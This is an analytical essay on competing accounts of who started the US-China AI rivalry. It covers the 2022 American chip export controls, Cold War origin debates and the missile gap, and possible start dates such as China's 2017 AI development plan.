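# Who started the US-China AI rivalry? Competing accounts and what they mean for policy

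## The events in dispute and the accounts given of them

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since the late 2010s each government has treated the other's progress as a national security issue. Washington restricts the sale of AI chips to China, and Beijing is trying to do without American technology. Officials, companies and scholars disagree about how the rivalry began. The disagreement matters for policy because people who argue for tighter controls or for new talks often support their case with an account of who started the rivalry.

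Accounts of the American chip rules of 7 October 2022 differ widely. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, barred Chinese buyers from getting the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. The US government presented the rules as protective. The bureau's press release that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists the uses that worried officials: weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. In it, Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, cited China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and tied it to surveillance and military modernisation.

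Chinese officials saw the export controls as containment. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the next day that Washington was abusing export controls to keep its "sci-tech hegemony" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022). China Daily (2022), a state newspaper, carried comments that Washington was systematically pushing against China's technological rise, even at the expense of American chip companies. Some Americans saw the aim in much the same way. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a new policy towards large parts of the Chinese technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of export controls as a "new strategic asset in the U.S. and allied toolkit",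 as quoted in a law firm's note on JD Supra, which is a larger ambition than keeping chips out of weapons.

Other critics focus on the people who pressed for the rules rather than on either government. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued from public documents that longtermists played a key part in the decision. Longtermists hold that the interests of far-future generations should weigh heavily in what people do today, and many of them fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, places the rules within a longer campaign in which technology firms invoked China to win contracts and looser regulation. But profit is a poor explanation for the chip rules in particular. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has called export controls "misguided", and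 a trade body that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed stronger ones. The longtermists in Jacobin's account did want the rules, but their motive was fear of advanced AI rather than profit.

Other observers focus less on the aim of the rules than on their place in a sequence. The note on JD Supra calls them the latest in a series of escalations in the trade war. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States takes harsher measures to slow Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

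### AI chips and export licences

The dispute over motive is hard to settle partly because of what the chips do. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, engineers run text or images through it, measure how wrong its output is, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An advanced AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does relatively few. The AI chip also moves the results quickly to memory and neighbouring chips, which matters because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

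A laboratory with weaker or fewer chips can still train models, but it needs more time and electricity, or better methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on some of both. It built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the earlier American restrictions, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

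The same chip can simulate a weapon, sort surveillance footage or run a shopping assistant. In the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the controls by citing the harmful uses of advanced chips, and that reasoning covers almost any buyer in China. A rule broad enough to keep the chips from the Chinese army also keeps them from Chinese companies. The effects alone therefore make it hard to tell protection from containment, so the argument has to be about intentions, or about whether officials could have written a narrower rule.

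Few firms can make such a chip, because the work is split among several companies that depend on one another. One company designs the circuits with specialised software. Another, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints them onto silicon in a factory that costs many billions of dollars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the two powers. The factory needs machines that draw extremely fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them, as an expert explains in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. According to Time's *The Only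 Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, the United States has chokepoints in chip design software, manufacturing equipment and the components of that equipment.

Export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, turn these positions into policy. The exporter tells officials what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use, and the officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence requirement can therefore be anything from a light check to an effective ban, depending on how officials treat applications. Under the 2022 rules, applications to supply Chinese-owned factories in China that make advanced chips faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse them by default, while officials judged applications for multinationals' factories case by case. Fortune (2022) reported that companies could still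 apply to sell to China, but that officials expected to refuse most applications. The US government can also put an organisation on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it the goods that the listing covers. Some of these requirements also apply to goods from third countries if they were made with American technology.

### A chronology that all sides accept

In 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for advanced manufacturing, including chips. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In 2017 China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The first Trump administration began a tariff war with China in 2018. It added the telecoms company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chip maker, in December 2020,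 according to the timeline in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The Biden administration introduced export controls on chips in October 2022 and extended them in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which competed with the best American models, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply, as Williams recounts in *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Before the May meeting, Zhang (2026) expected the most consequential bargaining to concern chips, AI models and supply chains. In September the two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for joint efforts to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The dispute over AI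 chips remained unresolved, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The accounts agree only on the dates. Nobody doubts that the tariffs came before the chip rules, but it is disputed whether one led to the other, or whether a fight over steel and soybeans belongs in a history of AI at all. The Huawei listing, too, first concerned telecoms equipment. Starting the list in 2015 also favours some accounts, because it puts a Chinese plan first.

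### Origin narratives and the three kinds of account

A writer turns a list of events into an origin narrative by saying when the rivalry began, who began it and why. The Nation's *Biden's China Problem* mocks one such narrative, a tale of the "betrayal of naive hopes" that it attributes to Washington policy-makers. The tale opens with Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger visiting a poor and isolated China, so readers see the United States as a benefactor before any quarrel begins.

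The date an account gives for the start of the rivalry does not always show whom it blames, so each part of the account needs its own evidence. Williams, who wants the United States to win, dates the new era of competition to two American events in late 2022, the chip rules in October and the release of ChatGPT in November. Yet he presents American policy since then as an answer to Xi's ambitions. Transformer's article dates American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan, but still lays much of the responsibility for what followed on American companies.

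In a defensive account, one side acted only in response to a threat from the other. In the American version, Washington is responding to China's military modernisation and its plans for technological leadership. In the Chinese version, Beijing seeks self-reliance because Washington is trying to hold China down. Both governments may believe their own version, but the two cannot both be complete, because each depends on the other side having acted unprovoked.

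Opportunistic accounts hold that states, firms or agencies started or fed the rivalry because they stood to gain from it. Some accuse a state, as in Mao Ning's charge of hegemony and the American charge that China wants to overtake the United States with the help of stolen technology. Others accuse private interests. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, describes the arms-race story as a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

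In a mutual escalation account, each side's precautions alarmed the other and neither alone is to blame. This account relies on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues fear an intense security dilemma over superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because some writers believe the first country to reach it could dominate the rest.

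All three kinds of explanation appear in He and Heeks's (2025) review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*. They found that officials and commentators who speak of an AI cold war mostly justify the phrase on national security grounds, while critics object that it promotes the interests of technology firms and defence contractors and produces self-reinforcing militarisation. These explanations can all be true at once. One official may fear China, another may want a larger budget, and a measure they both support may alarm Beijing. The serious disagreements are about how much each cause contributed and whether the rivalry would have taken the same course without one of them.

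Many people accept that the US and China are rivals in AI but reject the race narrative, the claim that they are in a contest over AI that one of them will win decisively. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* calls the race a "convenient fiction". Both guests on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) thought the word too simple. One of them, R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, said that in the United States talk of a race looks more like a justification that people attach to policies afterwards, whereas in China a political and economic drive to compete is more deeply built in. His distinction fits poorly with the idea that American firms invented the race.

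### Beginning, blame and policy

Arguments about the origins of the rivalry tend to mix up three questions: who began it, who is to blame, and what to do now. Who began it is a question of sequence and cause, which documents and dates can in principle answer. Assigning blame also requires judging whether the first mover had good reason to act, what else it could have done, and whether the response was proportionate. A country may begin a rivalry with a step it had every right to take, and the country that overreacts may deserve more of the blame.

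People can agree on who started the AI race and still disagree about whether starting it deserves credit or blame. At a Washington event in July 2025, Trump said, "America is the country that started the AI race," and then promised that it would also win. He was claiming credit, but a Chinese diplomat could quote the same sentence as a confession.

What to do now depends mostly on present facts. Kyle Chan, the other guest on the Brookings podcast, said that the export controls are limiting the computing power of Chinese laboratories and slowing them down in the near term. Whether he is right does not depend on who moved first. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to improve AI safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race, because they think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that humanity as a whole could lose control of such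 systems. Their argument would be seriously weakened if China started racing now, but not if it turned out that China had begun the rivalry in 2015.

The past is relevant to policy in one way, as evidence about motive. Reassurance may calm a government that armed itself out of fear, but one that armed itself for gain may see reassurance as an opportunity to exploit. This inference is weaker than it seems, because motives change. A government that entered a rivalry out of fear may, ten years later, have companies and ministries that depend on it.

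## What historians learned from arguing over who began the Cold War

The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union ran from the late 1940s to about 1990, and historians were arguing over who had started it while it was still going on. As with the AI rivalry, the central question was whether a rival acts from fear or from ambition. Since the 1990s, historians have been able to read some of both governments' files, which nobody studying the AI rivalry can do. They still disagree, but how their argument developed shows what kinds of evidence are relevant to a question about origins.

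### Three schools

For more than a decade after the Second World War, most American historians, later called the orthodox school, shared their government's view that Moscow was to blame. In *America Faces Russia* (1950), Thomas Bailey argued that Joseph Stalin broke the promises he had made at the Yalta conference of February 1945, forced client governments on Eastern Europe and conspired to spread communism across the world. Herbert Feis largely agreed and added that President Roosevelt had given too much away at Yalta. Both men dated the start of the Cold War to the Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe at the end of the war, and both thought that the Soviets were seeking to expand and that American policy was a reaction. Readers could draw from these books a case for containment, the policy of holding Soviet influence within its existing limits, and from Feis a warning against concessions.

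Revisionists instead blamed the United States. William Appleman Williams argued in *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy* (1959) that Americans had always built an empire while denying it, and that their leaders wanted an "open door" for American business in foreign markets. Gar Alperovitz, in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), held that the United States dropped the atomic bombs on an already defeated Japan to intimidate the Soviet Union. Joyce and Gabriel Kolko wrote in *The Limits of Power* (1972) that Washington was fighting any challenge to American economic and political privileges, whether or not it came from Moscow. Revisionists described the Soviet Union of 1945 as a ruined country, four years away from its first atomic test, that held Eastern Europe as a shield. They also moved the conflict's starting date. Alperovitz stressed August 1945, others began with the Allied intervention in the Russian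 Civil War, and Walter LaFeber went back to nineteenth-century quarrels over trade in East Asia. Revisionists rejected the premises of containment policy.

Post-revisionists accepted some of these findings but rejected the main charge. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The United States and the Origins of the Cold War, 1941–1947* (1972), concluded that neither side bore sole responsibility and stressed how far domestic politics limited what American leaders could do. His 1983 article set out the post-revisionist position for a generation of researchers. Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) traced American policy less to Soviet actions than to fears of economic collapse, revolutionary nationalism, British weakness and power vacuums across Europe and Asia. Both historians described suspicion that built up over several years, so neither had to identify a single day when the Cold War began.

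The policy that post-revisionism supported is less obvious. In *Simplicissimus*, a hostile essay on Gaddis, Stephanson wrote that Gaddis's early project was to defuse the revisionist critique of American responsibility. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2001) pointed to a different use, which is that an account blaming nobody suits governments that want to make peace. Such an account would have been a good basis for reconciliation if the Cold War had wound down as Mikhail Gorbachev hoped, without the collapse of the Soviet Union.

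The schools of Cold War history roughly match the accounts people now give of the AI rivalry. The orthodox school resembles the American defensive account. Revisionists saw the United States as opportunistic and the Soviet Union as defensive, and post-revisionists came closest to a mutual escalation account.

### What Vietnam changed and what the archives changed

Revisionism gained ground during the Vietnam War. The war provided no evidence of what Stalin or President Truman had wanted in 1945, but it changed what many Americans were ready to believe about their own government. Richardson (1972), reviewing the revisionist books, observed that for people then coming to political awareness, analogies between Vietnam and the origins of the Cold War carried "immediate conviction". The historian Arthur Schlesinger had already noted in *Origins of the Cold War* (1967) that sceptics had challenged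 the official explanation after every American war. Later writers blamed the War of 1812, officially fought for the freedom of the seas, on expansionists in Congress, and the Mexican War on a slaveholders' conspiracy. Some of these reassessments may be right, so the pattern doesn't refute the revisionists, but it is a reason to give little weight to the popularity of an origin narrative, which can rise or fall with unrelated events.

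The opening of Soviet archives after 1991 gave historians new evidence from the period itself. In *The New Cold War History* (American Diplomacy, 1998), Gaddis wrote that until the end of the 1980s historians had been working "within rather than after the event". They did not know how it would end and could establish the motives of only some of the main actors. His own view had changed by the time he published *We Now Know* (1997), in which he accepted that the two powers would have been rivals in any case but blamed Stalin for the form the rivalry took. According to *Review of We Now Know* (American Diplomacy, 1999), Gaddis argued that Stalin equated security with territory, took conciliation for weakness and extended to the lands under Red Army occupation the total control he had imposed on enemies at home. Gaddis also reasoned that Stalin had been freer to compromise than Truman, who faced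 loud opposition in Washington.

Leffler replied that Gaddis had abandoned post-revisionism for a more traditional interpretation and had declared the Cold War unavoidable under Stalin without looking closely at what Stalin did. In the interview *New Perspectives on the Cold War*, Leffler said that Western estimates had tremendously exaggerated the Soviet Union's actual power, as opposed to its potential power. The two positions are partly compatible, since Stalin may have been impossible to reassure while the West overrated his strength.

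### Jervis on whether fear was enough

Jervis asked whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, the mechanism that mutual escalation accounts rely on. He began by working out what the records should contain if fear alone had driven both sides. Leaders in Washington and Moscow would have been preoccupied with defence. They would have regretted the hostility and been open to ways of reducing it, while worrying that the other side would mistake reasonableness for weakness. They would have passed up chances to expand unless they thought their safety required it, but they would have expected the other side to take such chances. They would have suspected that friendly gestures were meant to make them lower their guard.

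Outward behaviour cannot confirm most claims about motive, because a government may arm itself or occupy a neighbour either in hope of gain or for fear of loss, and the two look the same to an observer. Jervis argued that if behaviour did reveal motive, governments caught in a security dilemma would presumably recognise it and try to cope with it. Scholars therefore have to go to the archives. He expected ambiguity even there, because scholars still cannot agree on whether the First World War was a security dilemma.

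Even when documents record a motive, whether it counts as offensive or defensive can depend on how far the historian follows the chain of means and ends. Jervis illustrated this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seemed at first to have put missiles in Cuba to protect the island and his own country. Later research suggested that he wanted them to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which makes the motive offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to shore up East Germany, which makes it defensive again. An official may truthfully describe the same measure as an attempt to gain an advantage and as an attempt to be safe.

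Jervis also distinguished two kinds of security dilemma. The ordinary kind rests on mistrust that better diplomacy could in principle overcome. In a deep security dilemma, both sides would be content with safety, but no available arrangement can make both feel safe. The obstacle may be technology, fear that the other side's power is growing dangerously, or an idea of safety that the other side cannot accept. For example, if each side feels secure only with the larger army, they cannot both feel secure. Two sides in a deep security dilemma have not missed a chance to radically improve relations, because no such chance existed.

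Jervis also considered explanations other than fear. The orthodox and revisionist accounts each give one power aims beyond security. Hardly anyone argues that both powers were aggressors, which Jervis put down to politics and psychology, since people find it uncomfortable to have nobody to sympathise with. Other scholars think the insecurity of leaders and factions within each country mattered more than that of the nation. They argue that Truman exaggerated the Soviet threat to win over the American public, and that once the public was aroused, politicians knew they would suffer if they tried to reduce tensions. Jervis did not adopt this explanation, but it matters for the AI case because if domestic pressures drive both governments, neither can do much to change the other's conduct.

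Jervis found that more than fear drove Soviet policy. Stalin took opportunities to expand in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea, and he held back in places like Greece mainly because he expected strong resistance. He also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. Jervis could not see what would have made Stalin feel secure, short of a complete American withdrawal from Western Europe and Soviet influence over the foreign policy of much of the continent. Stalin's successors were less frightening, but they could not promise to keep things as they were, because they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. In Vienna in 1961, President Kennedy complained to Khrushchev about Soviet efforts to eliminate free systems in countries associated with the United States. Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union was imposing nothing and that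 communism would triumph anyway.

American leaders, by contrast, would gladly have kept the world as it stood in 1945, but they did not believe it would stay that way. They feared that if one country fell to communism, others would follow, and that any sign of weak resolve would invite pressure, so they tried to shrink Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis concluded that fear drove the United States to seek gains, and that the effects were indistinguishable from those of expansionism.

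He did find security dilemmas within the conflict. After the mid-1960s both governments built up nuclear weapons because they feared falling behind, and Soviet forces in Europe, which were larger than necessary and arranged for attack, frightened the West without benefiting the Soviet Union. But he judged that the root of the conflict was, at best, a clash of social systems, and that even the best diplomacy could not have ended it until Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics was a class struggle.

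Jervis's evidence is uneven. He acknowledged that Soviet documents do not readily show how much Soviet leaders feared the West, and that even complete records might not reveal how they would have responded to a friendlier America. In his test, security also means preserving the status quo, which in 1945 suited the United States. A country that is ahead can sincerely describe its aims as defensive because it already has most of what it wants. Jervis recognized this, and warned in a note against giving such powers moral credit for being satisfied.

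### The missile gap

American fear of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 was sincere but mistaken, and several people benefited from it. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 paper by the analyst Howard Stoertz in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). At a forum transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan explained that officials feared a surprise attack might leave the United States unable to hit back in strength, because by 1961 it would have a few dozen missiles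 and would rely mainly on its bomber bases.

Later estimates were lower but still far too high. The table compares the February 1960 estimate with the numbers the CIA worked out afterwards. The figures come from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal history that the CIA released in 2011.

| Date | Actual ICBM launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
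| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts could detect Soviet test flights, and they assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the missile it kept testing. That missile, the SS-6, flew well but was a poor weapon because it needed enormous support facilities and burned super-cold fuel that crews could not store in the rocket for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for a smaller successor. A later estimate, published by the State Department, puts the entire SS-6 deployment at four launchers at one complex. American analysts did not know about this decision. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts were treating his claim as fact.

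The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that when Khrushchev's son asked why he was bluffing about Soviet missiles, he answered that the number "wasn't so important" and that what counted was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Tim Naftali, a historian of the Khrushchev years, said at the JFK Library that Soviet leaders knew they were behind and feared the Americans would take advantage of it. By trying to hide their weakness, they strengthened the American case for building more missiles.

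CIA analysts came close to seeing the mistake. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. One analyst calculated that a programme of the supposed size might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of them. But American spy planes had not covered large parts of the country, and the estimators reasoned that the lack of firm evidence did not rule out deployment. Kaplan described an earlier case of the same reasoning. In 1956 officials had expected the Soviet Union to build 500 long-range bombers. When CIA economists showed that it could not be doing so, others concluded that it must be building 500 missiles instead. Almost everyone in the intelligence agencies believed that Moscow wanted the ability to strike first, and they kept believing it as each piece of evidence for it failed.

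Satellite photographs, which began in August 1960, and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, closed the gap. The September 1961 estimate, which the State Department has published as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that turned out to include the true figure. The Air Force dissented and thought the Soviets already had about 50, partly because it considered Soviet foreign policy too aggressive for a country with few missiles.

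The Air Force had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles, because a bigger Soviet force justified a bigger American one. Democrats had an interest in them too, and Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and 1960. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the story that he was not told the facts until he became president. According to the National Park Service, his opponent in 1960, Vice President Nixon, would not rebut the claim of a gap because doing so would have revealed secret intelligence. Once in office, Kennedy backed Minuteman, a new American ICBM, although his administration soon knew there was no gap. On a secret White House recording, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy joked that he was one of those who had spread it.

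Governments do not always exaggerate their rivals' strength. Wohlstetter (1974), an American strategist, pointed out that after the missile gap scare, which lasted about three years, the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. The corrected estimates of 1961 came from better photographs and a well-placed spy, and even analysts with no motive to exaggerate would have needed that evidence.

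### Four tests for an origin narrative

The Cold War dispute suggests four questions to put to any account of how the AI rivalry began.

The answer to who started the Cold War can depend on where the account begins. If it begins in 1945 with Soviet control of Poland, the United States is reacting, but if it begins in 1918, with American and other Allied troops on Russian soil, the Soviet Union is. A historian with a good case can move the starting date by several years and reach much the same verdict. If the verdict flips, the historian has to defend the choice of date, because the other evidence isn't enough to support it.

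It also matters whose records a historian has used. Leffler wrote that Soviet motives "remain unknowable" and that he had therefore chosen to study the American side. The Washington Examiner's *Thank Gaddis* quoted this against him, but his candour was a virtue, because readers then know that his book can establish what Americans feared but not whether they were right. Many revisionists were less careful. Jervis noted that they came to see Soviet policy as fairly benign although most of their evidence concerned only the United States. The opposite error is also possible, since Soviet archives cannot refute what revisionists said about American motives.

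A third question is whether the fear would have existed without the people who profited from it. In the case of the missile gap, it would have. Without the Air Force dissent and Kennedy's speeches, the joint estimate for mid-1961 would still have been 140 to 200 launchers, because the CIA made the same mistake with no budget at stake. The people who profited made the fear stronger and longer-lasting. Jervis used a similar check against the strong revisionist claim that American leaders invented the Soviet threat or used it as an excuse for expansion. If they had, Canadian and West European leaders should have taken a calmer view of Soviet behaviour, and they apparently did not.

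The last test is whether anyone missed a real opportunity. In March 1952 Stalin proposed a united, neutral Germany, and George Kennan, the diplomat who had conceived containment, later criticised Washington for its unwillingness to explore such ideas. *Cold War Closure*, Prospect's review of Gaddis's *We Now Know*, drew the opposite lesson from the book, that Soviet leaders may have been willing to discuss settlements, but on terms the West could never have accepted. A writer who claims a missed opportunity should be able to name the offer and show that the other side would probably have taken it. Small opportunities pass this test more easily than large ones. Jervis wrote that the outlines of a European settlement both sides could tolerate were in place by the early 1950s, yet took almost a quarter of a century to formalise. He added that a full search for missed opportunities should include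 asking whether a tougher policy would have worked better, which advocates of conciliation seldom do.

### Where the comparison with the AI rivalry fails

Some critics of the phrase "AI cold war" cite the missile gap as a precedent for exaggerating Chinese AI, as He and Heeks report. The precedent fits only in part. Washington could not count Soviet launchers before it had satellites, whereas anyone could try DeepSeek's R1 and compare it with American models. Outsiders cannot easily check how the company got its computing power. American officials believe it relied on advanced American chips acquired through earlier purchases, shell companies or data centres abroad.

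The US and Chinese economies are also entangled in a way the American and Soviet economies never were. *The Second Cold War* (Schindler, Alami and colleagues, 2025) dates the present rivalry from the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and describes it as a competition for the central position in networks of infrastructure, digital technology, production and finance. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2020) warned that separating the two countries' technology would be messy and expensive, if it was possible at all. American and Soviet planners mostly had to worry about each other's weapons, but Washington and Beijing can each do the other serious damage by refusing to sell something. A step by either to rely less on the other can therefore look like preparation for economic attack.

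Private firms also play a different role than they did in the Cold War. American contractors built missiles for one customer, the government, while the leading AI companies sell to the public and compete with each other as fiercely as the two states do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and one between the superpowers. This makes it harder to say who profits, and the answer differs by country. The critics whom He and Heeks reviewed suspect technology and defence interests in the United States, but in China they point to the central government, which treats AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, firms and the public. They also object that a two-player story leaves out others, such as the European Union, which by one count holds about as many company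 patents in AI as China.

Ferguson nevertheless defends the parallel, which he calls "admittedly imperfect". He compares 2026 with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, because China could expect to need some months to match American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit serious flaws in software. He sees one great difference, which is that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up, while China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and exposed to an American first strike.

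Ferguson's own analogy is a reason for doubt. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in the late 1940s, and Jervis could not imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded Stalin to forgo the bomb. A weaker power that expects to catch up may prefer to wait. Ferguson cannot easily reply that Xi Jinping is a different kind of leader, because he attributes to Xi the "paranoid psychology of any Marxist-Leninist leader".

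Ferguson's argument depends on what Xi fears, and the Chinese files that might reveal it are closed. Ferguson's direct evidence is an article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, who called for more research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets. The rest is Ferguson's reasoning about what Xi "might reasonably entertain". Western observers of Moscow worked in much the same way before the Soviet archives opened. They searched speeches and newspaper editorials for hints, or deduced what the Kremlin would do from Marxist principles, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

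## When the rivalry began: five possible dates and the Chinese plan of 2017

Historians of the Cold War could make either side look like the aggressor by choosing where to start their accounts, and writers on the AI rivalry can do the same within a much shorter span. The five dates they use most fall between 2015 and 2022. Two mark Chinese government plans, one marks a board game, and two mark American government measures.

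### Five dates

The earliest date is May 2015, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published Made in China 2025. The plan covered ten sectors, from robots and aircraft to medical devices, and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. American officials cited it when they justified tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. This date suits the American defensive account because it makes the first move a Chinese attempt to push out foreign suppliers. But the plan was about factories, and it drew much of its inspiration from a German programme, Industrie 4.0. The link to AI became explicit in December 2017, when the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan for AI products, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. The action plan carried out tasks from both Made in China 2025 and the AI plan of that July.

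Dating the rivalry from 2015 also hides how old China's ambition was. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) traced China's faith in science and technology, and its efforts to buy, borrow or steal foreign know-how, back to Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from the late 1970s. A writer who wants a Chinese plan to come first therefore has no strong reason to start in 2015 rather than earlier.

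The next candidate is March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the best Go player of the past decade. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) reports that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called the match a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. If the rivalry began with this match, the first move came from a company that wanted to show what its methods could do, not from a government.

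The chronology fits AlphaGo less well than the professors' phrase suggests. Chinese ministries released a robotics plan in April 2016 and a three-year AI plan in May, and officials can hardly have written either from scratch in the weeks after the match. According to CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, the May plan carried out guidelines that the State Council had issued in 2015. AI was not among the fifteen large science projects the government announced that July, and it joined the list only in February 2017. Private investment came earlier. Ding cited figures showing that more Chinese AI companies appeared in 2014–2016 than in all previous years combined, and Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the technology giants had invested heavily well before the state set targets. AlphaGo probably hastened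 a policy that was already forming.

The date most familiar in Washington is 20 July 2017, when China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. American technology and defence circles noticed at once, according to Transformer. A sponsored article in The Atlantic by the consultancy Booz Allen and CSIS soon compared the coming contest with the space race. Lis Siegel, who researches the rivalry at Oxford, said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that American coverage presented the plan as a Sputnik moment. So an American-owned program had frightened Chinese officials, their response frightened Americans a year later, and people on both sides compared what had frightened them to Sputnik. The comparison is weak in the American case, because Sputnik was already in orbit, whereas the plan described what China hoped to have by 2030.

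Accounts that date the rivalry to 2018 treat AI as one front in a trade war that Washington opened with tariffs. The law firm's note that called the chip rules the latest escalation in that war implies this date, as do accounts that begin with the American measures against the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei. Siegel thinks the trade dispute played a secondary role by making relations more confrontational, but that nothing guaranteed AI would become the centre of the contest. The 2018 date overlooks the earlier alarm of some influential Americans. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had once doubted China's prospects, but by late 2017 he was warning forcefully in public that China was overtaking the United States. The date also leaves out Chinese industrial policy, Washington's stated reason for the tariffs.

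The last candidate is October 2022, when the United States imposed its chip controls, one of the two events Williams uses to mark the start of the new era. On this dating, the first move was an American rule, and the rule was clearly about AI. But China was already trying to do without foreign chips, though the controls probably made that effort more urgent. In 2017 the State Council had listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses and made chips for AI a research priority. In March 2018 Ding described a "catch-up" approach to hardware, in which the state funded national champions and encouraged companies to buy chip technology abroad, while firms such as Baidu designed their own chips.

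### What the State Council planned

The 2017 plan is important in almost all of these accounts. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the text in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The opening paragraphs express both fear and ambition, so they can support either reading of China's motives. The drafters wrote that major developed countries were making AI a national strategy and that China's security situation had become more complex. They concluded that China must seize the initiative and build a first-mover advantage.

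The drafters then set targets for three dates. One trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications all at world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

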